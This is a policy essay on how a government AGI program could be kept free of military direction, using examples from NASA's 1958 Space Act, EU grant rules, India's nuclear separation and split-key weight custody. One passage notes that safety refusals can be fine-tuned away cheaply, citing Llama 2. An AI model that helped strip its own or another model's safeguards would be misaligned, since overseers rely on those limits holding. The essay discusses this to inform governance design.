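# Legal and Organizational Firewalls for Keeping a State AGI Program Civilian

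## What a state AGI program is and what a firewall would separate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means artificial intelligence that can do the whole range of human mental work. A program to build AGI is a state program if a government owns it, directs it or is its main funder. Since 2024, several advisory bodies and researchers, most of them American, have proposed or sketched such programs, and they disagree about whether the armed forces, a civilian agency or a group of allied governments should run one. A firewall is a legal or organizational barrier that separates a civilian program from military direction, weapons work or military use. A firewall can block one of these without blocking the others. For example, a civilian agency that makes every decision about training a model but then gives the armed forces a copy has kept out only military direction.

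Definitions of AGI vary, and the definition people choose influences the institution they propose. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) defines AGI as systems that equal or beat people in every cognitive domain and surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research group Forethought, sets a slightly lower bar, which is matching the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. AGI in this economic sense looks more like a telephone network than a bomb, and Forethought accordingly takes a telecommunications body as its model.

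By October 2026, the United States had a coordinating committee but no AGI program. On October 4, President Donald Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that also includes the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force has no statutory authority, as Stan noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), and the companies that build the models had just signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. Federal agencies had also committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, according to Stan's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026), but the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes the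 mission as an effort to apply AI to science. Still, an intelligence chief already leads the American effort with a Pentagon official on his committee, even though there is not yet a program for their agencies to take over.

China may have gone further. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo to the president from the Special Competitive Studies Project, counted at least two Chinese national programs that openly aim to reach AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The think tank was urging the United States to race for AGI at the time, and it relied largely on the institutes' descriptions of themselves.

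### Who would be in charge

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put AGI at the top of its 2024 recommendations. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" and to give the executive branch multiyear authority to sign contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also asked Congress to direct the secretary of defense to issue a "DX rating" for items in the AI supply chain, the top rank in a federal priority system, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before any others. The commission named no lead agency. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to run through contracts with companies and that the commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch. He pointed out that Apollo and the Manhattan Project both worked through contractors. A civilian agency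 ran Apollo and the Army ran the Manhattan Project, so the use of contractors doesn't determine whether a program is under civilian control. Under the DX proposal, the program's priority for chips and equipment would depend on a decision by the defense secretary, whoever led the program.

The Special Competitive Studies Project made a more definite proposal for several parallel "moonshots" to acquire AGI for national security purposes. A general officer would lead one of them, a computing cluster on a military installation near Washington, under the supervision of the President's AI czar.

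In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk, warn against a centralized American project. In their scenario, the US government races to build advanced AI and to establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. They say such a project could impose safeguards centrally and limit the spread of dangerous models. But they rate its risks of war, loss of control over AI and authoritarian lock-in as high, and would rather see governments work together to build the means to halt AI development.

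In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield proposes that the United States lead a public-private partnership with allied governments and AI companies, with allies sharing control. The partnership would start with a pilot project, raise investment as the pilot proved itself, and later absorb the remaining projects. Access to scarce advanced chips would be the incentive to join. Belfield expects this arrangement to be more legitimate, more peaceful and less prone to misuse than a project run by one state or by large technology firms.

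Forethought's model is Intelsat, the organization that the United States, European nations, Canada, Japan and Australia formed in 1964 to own a global communications satellite system. Members voted in proportion to their use of the system. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 percent, but fourteen kinds of important decision required a further 12.5 percent, so the United States needed the support of at least some European members. COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, managed the system and hired other firms to develop the technology. In 1973 a permanent agreement capped the American vote at 40 percent and began to move management away from COMSAT.

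An AGI project modeled on Intelsat would answer to a board of governments and be managed by a company, with no defense ministry in the structure. But Forethought notes that militaries set up their own satellite systems, so Intelsat may have stayed commercial partly because the armed forces had an alternative. Forethought also concedes that AGI has more important military applications than communications satellites had.

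### Nationalizing the companies

A government could also take over AI that private firms have built instead of building its own. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) distinguishes "hard" nationalization, or outright government ownership, from "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the big AI companies, and senior Trump administration officials reportedly held preliminary talks with firms including OpenAI and Anthropic about giving the government shares or part of their profits.

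The argument for nationalizing AI companies is that it is dangerous to leave decisions about AI to a few executives. Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects that the public cannot see what happens inside the laboratories. By his account, a draft bill that Anthropic supports would have regulators block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage on the order of $1 billion. Thierer replies that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support, that competition and free speech would suffer, and that broad taxes or general regulation can address the real problems. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) accuses Republicans of hypocrisy for denouncing socialism and now welcoming government stakes.

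Public ownership would not necessarily spread power more widely, though. Gibbons, in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), compares the heads of AI companies to an American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, and reports that most Americans are uncomfortable with that presidential authority too. Nationalization could move the decision from a company head to a president. The debate is also mainly about public versus private ownership. If the government owned half of an AI company, that would not settle which department votes the shares or whether the armed forces get the models.

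### How likely a government-led project is

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a forecasting study, estimated how likely it is that a government-led project will build and acquire an AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold, if such a system first appears in the United States by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped, and also acquired the finished model and could deploy it as it saw fit. Regulation did not count, and neither did buying a model after a company had finished it.

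Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy took part in a three-hour online workshop that followed the IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each participant made a private forecast, saw the others' forecasts and reasons under pseudonyms, looked at historical data on 35 American innovations in five classes, joined a discussion and then forecast again. The organizers averaged the answers and did not press for agreement.

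| Class of past US technology | Share led by the government |
|---|---|
| Megaprojects costing over 0.1 percent of GDP | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% |
| Technologies with beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Earlier AI developments | 23% |

The organizers' model gives a 59 percent chance of a government-led project when it weights every class equally. The participants settled on 34 percent, with an average 90 percent interval from 11 to 61 percent. Several thought the US government would prefer to support private firms, would move too slowly, or would wait and acquire a model after someone else had built it. The participants gave 14 percent to a consortium of laboratories under government coordination, 9 percent to a single willing contractor, 4 percent each to a government laboratory and to nationalizing a company midway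 through the work, and 3 percent to legal compulsion.

The participants saw a 46 percent chance that the Defense Department or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project, if there is one. After accounting for the chance that there isn't, a military or intelligence project comes out at about 16 percent and a civilian one at about 18. The historical cases favor military or intelligence control much more strongly, with a simple average of 77 percent across the classes, but the organizers had not calculated that number in time to show the participants. Estimates from eleven people with intervals this wide can't settle the matter, and the discussion barely changed them. I would also be careful not to read too much into "civilian", because the study assigned control to whichever body makes most of the decisions on training and deployment, so a project could share its model with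 the Pentagon and still count as civilian.

### How a military comes to direct a civilian program

Military capture is the process by which defense bodies come to set a civilian program's goals, budget, secrecy or uses. It does not require a formal transfer, and it happens where ultimate control is unclear. For example, two workshop participants disagreed about who would ultimately control a project at an Energy Department site if the Defense Department only assisted it.

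One way a military could influence a state AGI program is by shaping its goals. A general-purpose model has no single mission, so someone must choose which abilities to train and test first. Chessen and Martell, in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), argue for a civilian program but include advanced cyber defense among its practical aims. A defense ministry would want a say in that work from the start.

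The Defense Department can gain influence over a civilian program that depends on its money. It has a large budget and, as three workshop participants observed, more bipartisan support for its spending than civilian agencies have. A civilian agency that runs short can ask the department for funds, and the department can attach milestones to them. A priority rating gives the department similar leverage over equipment.

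Staffing matters both at the top, where a general may run the project, and lower down. If military involvement brings security clearances, the project may lose foreign nationals, many of whom work at the leading laboratories, and keep only people the security agencies have approved. Losing the foreign nationals would be a substantial loss.

A state AGI program can become secret for good reasons. A valuable model needs protection from theft, and Belfield expects that companies seeking the highest levels of security may need help from intelligence agencies. Once those agencies decide who may see information about the program, outside scientists and many legislators can no longer check what it is doing.

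The last channel is custody of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who holds a copy can run and alter the model. A cluster on a military base would put the weights within the military's physical reach, even if the program were formally civilian.

### The case for civilian status, and against it

Chessen, a former diplomat, and Martell, who was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, make the fullest argument for a civilian program. They compare the Manhattan Project, which was secret and military, with Apollo, which was public and civilian. Each took about 0.4 percent of US economic output a year, or about $100 billion today. They draw a warning from nuclear power, which they argue lost public trust through its association with weapons, despite only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years. Cost also hurt the industry, so the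 comparison supports their case less than they suggest. An open program would also spread AI skills through the economy, which they think is the source of national strength, and make it easier for foreign researchers and allied governments to join.

The last and weakest of Chessen and Martell's four arguments is that a peaceful, scientific framing would make a race with China less likely. Apollo was a race against a rival, and they want their program to secure American leadership in AI, including in defense applications. A Chinese planner would have little reason to be reassured by the word "civilian" unless it was backed by a barrier that outsiders could check.

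Those who favor putting the program under the military cite speed and security. The Special Competitive Studies Project expects a military base to offer fast permitting, military engineers, and easy government access to the finished system. Four workshop participants thought a national security agency was the natural choice to run the project because national security would be the main reason to start it.

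The other objection is duplication, since armed forces that cannot use the civilian program will want a second one. How much this matters depends on cost. The Special Competitive Studies Project believes the country can afford several AGI projects at once, but Belfield expects frontier training by 2030 to need cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. If Belfield is right, few governments will pay for two programs, and the pressure to open the civilian one to the military will be strong.

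### Five devices and six ways to fail

Governments have tried five main devices for keeping a program civilian. A civilian lead agency is a non-military body that the law makes responsible for the program by default. A charter restriction is a clause in the founding law, treaty or resolution that limits the program's purposes or forbids certain kinds of work. A classified annex is a separate secret unit, inside or beside the civilian program, that does the program's defense work so the rest can stay open. A use agreement states in writing what the military may do with the program's products. Anthropic and the Defense Department had a dispute over terms of this kind in 2026. An oversight board is a body outside the chain of command that reviews the program and may have the power to block decisions.

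Any of these can give way, and often the text of the rule survives when it does.

- Repeal: the legislature, or the members of a treaty, strike out the barrier or amend it.
- Reinterpretation: the words stay and officials read them differently. "Peaceful purposes" can exclude all military activity (the non-military reading) or only aggression (the non-aggressive reading), and a government can move from the first to the second without changing a letter.
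- Exception: the rule allows for special cases, and the special cases grow until they cover the work that the rule was meant to stop.
- Emergency override: an executive invokes an override clause, a provision that lets it set normal rules aside in war or emergency.
- Vacancy: the barrier depends on a board or an official, and the seats stand empty, so nobody is there to object.
- Displacement: the military work moves to a separate military program. The civilian program keeps its charter, and the work goes on under whatever rules the new program has.

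## Where the line between civilian and military work can be drawn

Whoever designs a firewall has to choose a control point, the stage for separating civilian from military work. It can be the program's funding, the institution in charge, the work itself (including its staff, machines and buildings), or the use of the result. Barriers at the early stages are usually easier to inspect, because budgets and buildings leave records, but they also let more military work through, since a military use may appear only at the end.

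| Control point | What someone checks | Who checks | Evidence of a violation | Usual evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Grants and budget lines | Funding agency, auditors | Payments, contracts | Pay for the military follow-up from another budget |
| Institution | Who has legal authority | Legislature, courts | Orders and signatures | Joint committees, informal requests |
| Stated purpose | Founding law, project proposals | Agency lawyers, legislature | A document with a military aim | Careful wording |
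| Facility | Sites, equipment, materials | Inspectors | Missing material, broken seals | Use a site that inspectors don't visit |
| Staff | Employers, clearances, secondments | Personnel and security offices | Payrolls, door logs | Consultants, job changes |
| Information | Secrecy labels, access lists | Classification officers | Leaks, unexplained gaps in publication | Classify the military work |
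| Model weights | Number and location of copies | Security staff, key holders | Access logs, large data transfers | Copy the weights while the model runs |
| Computing power | Size and timing of jobs | Data center operators, auditors | Power use, chip logs | Small jobs, several sites |
| End use | Users and their requests | Whoever hosts the model | Usage logs | A private copy, or a contractor as go-between |

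### Funding: the European civil-only rule

The European Union separates civilian from military research when it awards grants. Horizon Europe, its research program for 2021 to 2027, may normally pay only for work with an exclusive focus on civil applications. Applicants declare on the standard form that their project qualifies, and the European Commission can compare the declaration with the work plan and the accounts. Defense research has its own budget, the European Defence Fund.

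The rule covers a project's aims, so an army can still buy a sensor that a Horizon team developed for farmers. Other public money may even help adapt it for military use. In October 2026 the European Parliament approved AGILE, a €115 million program that will support projects adapting civilian technologies for defense, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs approve €115m defence fund to fast-track tech from lab to battlefield* (2026).

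The EU began to loosen the civil-only rule in 2025. The Commission proposed an exception on April 22, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and the Council*. Research ministers accepted dual-use projects (those with both civilian and military applications) in September but wanted limits on them, according to Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme*. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* made the exception law in December. Lawmakers justified it by citing Russia's war against Ukraine and arguing that existing programs, including the defense fund, could not deliver support at the necessary scale or speed. They called the exception "targeted", limited it to the current budget period and told the Commission to oversee it using existing monitoring data.

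The exception applies to the European Innovation Council, the part of Horizon Europe that finances start-ups. Since June 2026, companies with dual-use products, including AI, have been able to apply for grants of up to €2.5 million and equity investments of up to €30 million. A separate €100 million call offers equity to companies in areas such as missile defense and drones. EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (2026) describes it as the first direct equity investment in defense companies by any EU funding program.

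Member governments now want to go further in the 2028–2034 program. The Council of the EU's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026) lists a "dual-use by design" approach among the program's general principles and would let the innovation council fund defense-focused technology up to a capped amount. The governments agreed on this position on June 26, 2026, according to the European University Association, or EUA (2026), but they have yet to settle the final law with the Parliament. They backed dual use as a principle only fourteen months after the Commission proposed a narrow exception. An advantage of drawing the line at the funding stage is that anyone could follow this change in public documents, but the line still weakened during a war on the Union's border.

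### Institution and stated purpose

An institutional line between civilian and military work depends on who may sign decisions. The law can give a civilian body authority over hiring, training runs and release, and a court or legislative committee can later demand to see the signed orders. Informal influence is harder to detect. For example, a defense official on a joint committee can ask a civilian agency to test a particular AI capability first, and the agency can agree without any change in its formal powers.

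A purpose test classifies work by what it is for. The US Space Act of 1958 uses such a test when it leaves activities primarily associated with weapons and military operations to the Defense Department. Lawyers apply the test to proposals and mission statements, so they can detect a violation only if somebody wrote down the military aim. For AI, cyber defense is the difficult case because a team that wants to protect software must first find its flaws, and an attacker could use the team's report of those flaws.

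### Facilities: India's separated reactors

In 2005 India agreed with the United States to separate its civilian nuclear sites from its military ones in exchange for access to nuclear trade. It had 22 power reactors running or under construction, not counting fast breeders, which can produce plutonium as they run. Under its separation plan of March 2006, India put 14 of the 22 on the civilian side, in stages up to 2014, and kept the other eight and the breeders outside inspection. Inspectors already covered four of the 14, and Russia was building two more on terms that required inspection, so the plan extended inspection to eight more reactors. India chose which reactors to list, and it considered location as well as function. It kept a facility inside a larger strategic site off the civilian list even if that facility normally did no strategic work.

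The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the civilian side under an agreement its board approved in 2008. Operators keep accounts of their nuclear material, which inspectors compare with the fuel they can count and measure. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. Anyone who diverted fuel to a weapon would risk leaving a shortfall in the accounts, a broken seal or a gap in the footage. Small amounts matter because the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly what a first bomb would take.

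These checks can show whether civilian material stays civilian, but they don't cover the eight other reactors. Critics including the physicists Zia Mian and M. V. Ramana objected in 2006 that importing uranium for the civilian reactors would free India's own uranium for weapons.

Under the plan, India offered to open a fuel reprocessing plant at Tarapur in "campaign" mode, meaning that inspection applies only while the plant handles inspected material. A data center that alternated between civilian and military jobs would need a similar arrangement. Its inspectors would also have to make sure that no copy of a civilian model stayed on the machines when military jobs began.

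### Staff and information

Staff rules govern who may work on a program, who employs them and whether they can hold a military post at the same time. Payrolls and clearance lists make a breach fairly easy to trace. But a researcher who leaves a civilian laboratory for a defense contractor will remember which methods worked. Separate laboratories can slow this transfer of knowledge, but they require duplicate teams.

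Military work also changes who may take part. When EU lawmakers opened Horizon Europe to dual-use projects, they allowed the Commission to restrict those projects to organizations from member states and selected partner countries, and to exclude companies under outside control. They left the rules for purely civilian grants unchanged. A state AGI program with foreign researchers would have to decide whether to restrict participation each time it accepted a military task. Separating the staff allowed to do military work from the rest would be harder if they all worked on one model.

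Information barriers are meant to keep military secrets from civilian staff and to keep civilian results open. Failures of secrecy tend to become known through leaks, but if officials quietly classify a civilian result, outsiders have almost no evidence to find. A legislature could request a yearly count of withheld results without seeing the results, which would at least show whether the number was growing.

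### Why AI changes the choice

A civilian AI model and a military one can be identical, unlike a power reactor and a bomb, which an inspector can tell apart. The same weights can help a hospital schedule its operating rooms or an air force schedule its strikes, depending on what the user requests.

Copying makes the problem worse because it leaves the original file in place, whereas stealing plutonium leaves a shortfall. If someone sent a model's weights to a defense ministry, an inventory of the civilian data center would still be complete. Making the copy would also cost almost nothing compared with training the model.

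A developer can train a model to refuse military requests, but anyone with a copy can remove the refusals by training it further on a small set of examples. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 on a single chip. Often a new prompt is enough to put a civilian model to military use, because the model already has the ability and nobody trained it to refuse.

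The older control points still matter while a model is in training, but a firewall also needs separate controls on copies and uses of the model, because the military could start using a civilian model after training ends.

### Model weights: split keys and kill switches

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from January, develops Forethought's earlier Intelsat model into a project with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the AI's weights and distribute parts among the founders. Two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

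A method that Adi Shamir published in 1979 would produce a six-of-nine rule, though Forethought does not specify the cryptography. The project encrypts the weights with a key, treats the key as a number and picks a random polynomial of degree five, *f*, with *f*(0) equal to the key. Each founder receives a different point on the curve, such as *f*(1) or *f*(2). Six points determine a polynomial of degree five, so any six founders can work out the key together. Five founders learn nothing about the key, because their points fit every possible key equally well (the arithmetic takes place in a finite number system).

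This protects weights in storage. A model's weights normally have to be readable for it to run, so once six founders agree, the operators of a data center could copy them unless special hardware hid the weights from them. Forethought's other lock applies to running models. Half of the project's data centers would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founders would have access to kill switches. A kill switch can stop the machines it controls, but not a copy somewhere else.

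Forethought intends both locks to prevent American defection, such as the United States taking full control of the data centers after the project had created AGI. They would also hinder a seizure by the American military, but would do less to prevent military use that the founders support. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", and with one more founder they would have the six votes needed to unlock the weights for a defense project.

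The draft treaty in the note's appendix omits the split weights and the kill switches, and it does not ban military use. The closest it comes to a ban is a promise to cooperative non-members not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty or to persecute people at home. Deploying a model or releasing its weights would require two-thirds of the votes. Choosing customers for a deployed model is not listed as a major decision, so it would presumably need only a simple majority. Forethought gives the United States 52 percent of the votes, so in that case the United States could approve the Pentagon as a customer by itself.

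### Computing power and end use

Large numbers of chips are easier to monitor than files. Belfield proposes that companies notify the government before frontier training runs and that auditors of the largest data centers receive regular, anonymized usage reports. Auditors could also send cryptographic challenges to chips at random. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. This protects commercial secrets, but the auditor can't distinguish a military run from a civilian run of equal size.

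Such checks would be most useful against a secret attempt to train a new frontier model. Belfield estimates that by 2030 the data center for the largest possible training run could need 5 gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people. Adapting an existing model takes far less power. Forethought's draft treaty would require approval for training runs above 10<sup>27</sup> operations, but a team could adapt a finished model for military work without coming near that threshold.

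The EU has not tried to keep its computing power civilian. In the regulation that made the targeted exception for start-ups, lawmakers also wrote that AI Gigafactories, the very large computing centers the EU is promoting, should become key infrastructure for AI in defense. A university with a civil-only grant and a missile manufacturer could both use the same center. Any separation between them would then depend on how the center schedules jobs and who can see the stored data.

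Controlling a model's end use most directly addresses what people worry about. The organization that hosts the model can verify its customers and search the logs for forbidden requests, and a contract with a defense department can define what is forbidden. This works only while the model runs on machines the host can monitor. If the armed forces run a copy on a classified network, the civilian program may never see the logs. Even on monitored machines, the logs will show only the contractor if a contractor submits the requests and passes on the answers.

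### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and described no immediate threat to the public. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Suppose a civilian state AGI program had made the same discovery.

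The work would have passed the first five control points. A civilian agency would have spent civilian money on a test by its own researchers, in its own data center, for a stated defensive purpose. Anthropic gives the same reason for its tests, saying that early discovery gives defenders time to act. But the result could also be valuable to any agency that intercepts communications. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's code-making and code-breaking agency, warned on December 2 that adversaries already collect encrypted information in the hope of reading it later.

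Information would be the first control point to require a decision. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and exact timelines. A few days earlier, Anthropic had handled another result more openly. Its models had found a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the newer encryption standards, and the company showed the work to outside cryptographers and the government before publishing it. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that outside experts judged the attack impractical. A civilian program would need someone to decide how openly to handle each finding, often before anyone knew how serious it was.

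A model that found the weaknesses once could probably find them again, so its weights would need as much protection as the report. Both companies tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to stop models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A national program could go further and split the decryption key among several civilian agencies. Monitoring computing power would help little, because an auditor would see only an ordinary test.

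Even the defensive response was partly military in its end use. The NSA urged the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption, and its guidance told them to find and remove several methods that the government does not approve. A charter that barred all military use might, if read literally, stop a civilian program from helping the armed forces fix their networks, which hardly anyone would want. A ban on offensive use alone would allow the warning, but it would also give the NSA the information, and outsiders would have no good way to check whether the agency also used it to read foreign messages.

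Nobody can own a mathematical fact as they own a machine, so the practical question is who decides when to reveal it. A private company starts with some control over that decision because Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, covers information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. A company's independent discovery normally falls outside that definition. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore negotiate over disclosure, although under some political pressure. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, responded to their announcement by reminding AI companies of the voluntary White House accord that six of them had signed in September.

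In a state program, the same finding would be government information from the start, and the 2009 order lists cryptology among the subjects that officials may classify. Public ownership would therefore make it easier for security agencies to take control of the finding, even if the program's charter were strictly civilian. The United States already has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for intelligence use. Under its 2017 charter, the NSA provides the secretariat, and the Defense Department and the CIA sit on the review board with civilian departments such as Commerce and the Treasury. If officials handled a cryptographic weakness in the same way, the agency that discovered it would be one of many participants in the decision, or would have no say at all.

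An international program would not necessarily do better. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the project owns its intellectual property, but disclosing a dangerous finding is not among the major decisions, so the United States could decide whether to disclose with its own votes. Drafters who want a civilian official to make that decision would have to name that official in the founding law and set a deadline for warning the people whose systems are at risk.

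## A civilian lead agency: the design of the NASA Space Act

The National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 created NASA, an agency headed by a civilian, and made it responsible by default for the country's space activities. All three armed services were already developing space technology at the time. The act left weapons and defense to the Defense Department and let the president decide whether a given activity belonged to NASA or the Defense Department.

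### The fight over space after Sputnik

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik I, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957, the United States had no single space program. According to NASA (2023), the Air Force was developing the Atlas, Titan and Thor missiles, the Army the Jupiter, and the Navy the Polaris. Even Vanguard, a scientific satellite project for the International Geophysical Year, depended on a Navy rocket. A civilian program would have to rely largely on what the military owned.

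The military services all wanted a larger role in space. *Into the Unknown Together* (Erickson 2005), a history by an Air Force officer, reports that the Air Force asked for $1.5 billion for space in fiscal 1959, partly for a lunar system to gather intelligence. The defense secretary's office approved $177 million. The Air Force also set up a directorate of astronautics on December 10, 1957, but disbanded it three days later after President Dwight Eisenhower complained. The Army offered to build a reconnaissance satellite much like one the Air Force was already developing. It also proposed to put people in space as research into moving troops by missile. In February 1958 the Defense Department opened the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), and in March Eisenhower put all military and scientific space projects under it. Congress, however, gave ARPA authority over civilian space projects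 for only one year.

Eisenhower had come to regret letting the military services run the missile program, and he did not want them to fight over space as well. He also preferred a civilian agency for a security reason that was less public. The United States was developing satellites to photograph the Soviet Union, and Erickson argues that an openly peaceful program was meant to draw attention away from them and help establish that satellites could pass over other countries.

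James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became Eisenhower's science adviser in November 1957. *The Budget Bureau's Administrative Doctrine and the Creation of an Independent NASA* (Finan, 2023) reports that by mid-December he had recommended separating civilian from military space work. Killian and his colleagues thought military need should not set the limits of space research, and he told Eisenhower that NASA had to have "the dominating position" in space.

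Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, saw space as a race for national survival. His subcommittee on military preparedness heard about 70 witnesses, most of them from the Defense Department, and still recommended a civilian agency. This helped Eisenhower, because the department had powerful allies in Congress. But Johnson also wanted a strong military program, and he didn't want a civilian agency to be able to obstruct it.

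Defense officials expected to stay in charge. At a White House meeting on February 3, Donald Quarles, the deputy defense secretary, suggested that his department lead and that the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) solve research problems for it. NACA, a civilian agency founded in 1915, had long done such work for military aircraft.

### A bill drafted without the Pentagon

The Bureau of the Budget, which helped presidents organize the executive branch, compared four possible homes for the program. It rejected the Defense Department because the civilian projects had little to do with the department's main mission. It rejected the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that Congress had created in 1946 to run the nuclear program, because rockets would burn chemical fuel. It decided that a new department of science would take too long to set up. That left NACA, which had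 about 8,000 employees and good relations with the armed forces. Eisenhower approved the choice on March 5, 1958.

A 17-member committee ran NACA and picked its director, and NACA's leaders wanted the new agency to keep a board with real power as a buffer against politics. The Bureau of the Budget insisted on a single head, appointed by the president and accountable to him. Finan gives the Bureau much of the credit for NASA's independence. He may be partial, since his father supervised the drafting, but the disagreement over the board is well documented. The Bureau's design made it harder for a military faction to steer the agency through a committee, but it also left no board to resist a president who wanted to use the agency for military purposes.

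The drafters kept the Defense Department out of the drafting until March 26, then gave it and nine other agencies until noon on March 31 to comment. Quarles asked for the department's relationship with NASA to resemble its old one with NACA, and the Bureau refused. The bill reached Congress on April 2, before the department had time to organize its objections, so the department raised them in Congress.

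### What Congress changed

Most of the argument was about an exception for military work. Every version made a civilian agency responsible for space in general, but Erickson's comparison of the drafts shows that the exception differed between them.

| Version | Work covered by the exception | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's bill | Weapons systems and military operations | The civilian agency may work with the Defense Department or on its behalf |
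| House | Adds national defense and the research it needs | The civilian agency must cooperate with the department |
| Senate | Development of weapons systems, and military operations | The department is responsible and directs the work |
| Final Act | The Senate's list plus the House's additions | The department is responsible and directs the work; the president decides what falls under the exception |

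John McCormack, the House majority leader, worried at first that the military exception would strip the civilian agency of its authority, because the Defense Department could call nearly anything military. "Through the word 'except' you take all the powers away," he told witnesses. NACA had only done research, but NASA would launch and operate its own spacecraft, and defense officials feared they would need its permission for theirs. Herbert York, ARPA's chief scientist, did not see why a civilian agency should have any say over reconnaissance satellites. By the end of the hearings, McCormack had agreed to resolve doubts in favor of the military.

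The final wording gave the military more control than Eisenhower's bill had proposed. The bill would have let NASA act for the Defense Department even on weapons, but the Act put the department in charge of them. The House's additions also extended this exception to civilian control beyond weapons to "the defense of the United States" and the research needed for it.

Congress also added two coordinating bodies. Johnson wanted a strong policy board, which Eisenhower saw as an intrusion on his authority. On July 7 they agreed on a National Aeronautics and Space Council chaired by the president. The House wanted a Civilian-Military Liaison Committee, although the Bureau thought agencies could coordinate without one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A New Look at the US Space Effort* compared the legislators to a man who builds a picture window facing a noisy street and then has to buy drapes,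 because they had separated the civilian and military programs and then had to create bodies to reconnect them.

### How the Act assigns work

NASA's *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 (Unamended)* (1958) reproduces the law as Eisenhower signed it on July 29. Its main rule, in section 102(b), assigns US-sponsored space activities to a civilian agency, except those "peculiar to or primarily associated with" weapons development, military operations or defense, which belong to the Defense Department.

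The two halves of that phrase set different tests. An activity is peculiar to the military if nobody else has a use for it, such as building warheads. An activity can be primarily associated with the military even if civilians also use it, so someone has to weigh the military uses against the civilian ones. The Act doesn't specify whether to weigh them by money, number of users or importance, or whether to count present or future uses.

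The Space Act specifies only who decides whether NASA or the Defense Department is responsible for an activity. Section 102(b) leaves that decision to the president, and section 201(e) requires the president to assign responsibility for major activities and settle disputes between agencies. Under section 204(c), if the NASA administrator and the defense secretary cannot agree about an action that harms either one's responsibilities, either may take the matter to the president, whose decision is final. The president does not have to give reasons for a ruling or report it to Congress.

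Section 201(e)(4) also let the president authorize NASA and the Defense Department to work on the same kind of activity at once, so the law protected a civilian program without giving it a monopoly.

Section 202 requires that the administrator and the deputy be "appointed from civilian life" and bars them from holding any other job, so a serving defense official cannot also run NASA. The civilian requirement is weaker than it sounds because the Act does not define civilian life or set a waiting period for former officers. The 1947 law that created the post of defense secretary, by contrast, originally excluded anyone who had been a regular officer on active duty in the previous ten years. Congress can also make exceptions, as it did in 1989 when it passed a law allowing President George H. W. Bush to appoint Rear Admiral Richard Truly to run NASA.

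Other clauses favored the civilian side. For four years, section 302 let the president move units from other agencies into NASA if their work related mainly to NASA's functions, but it gave no power to move units out. Section 303 opened NASA's information to the public unless it was classified or another law required secrecy, and denied the administrator any authority under the Act to withhold information from the responsible committees of Congress.

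### The openings in the wall

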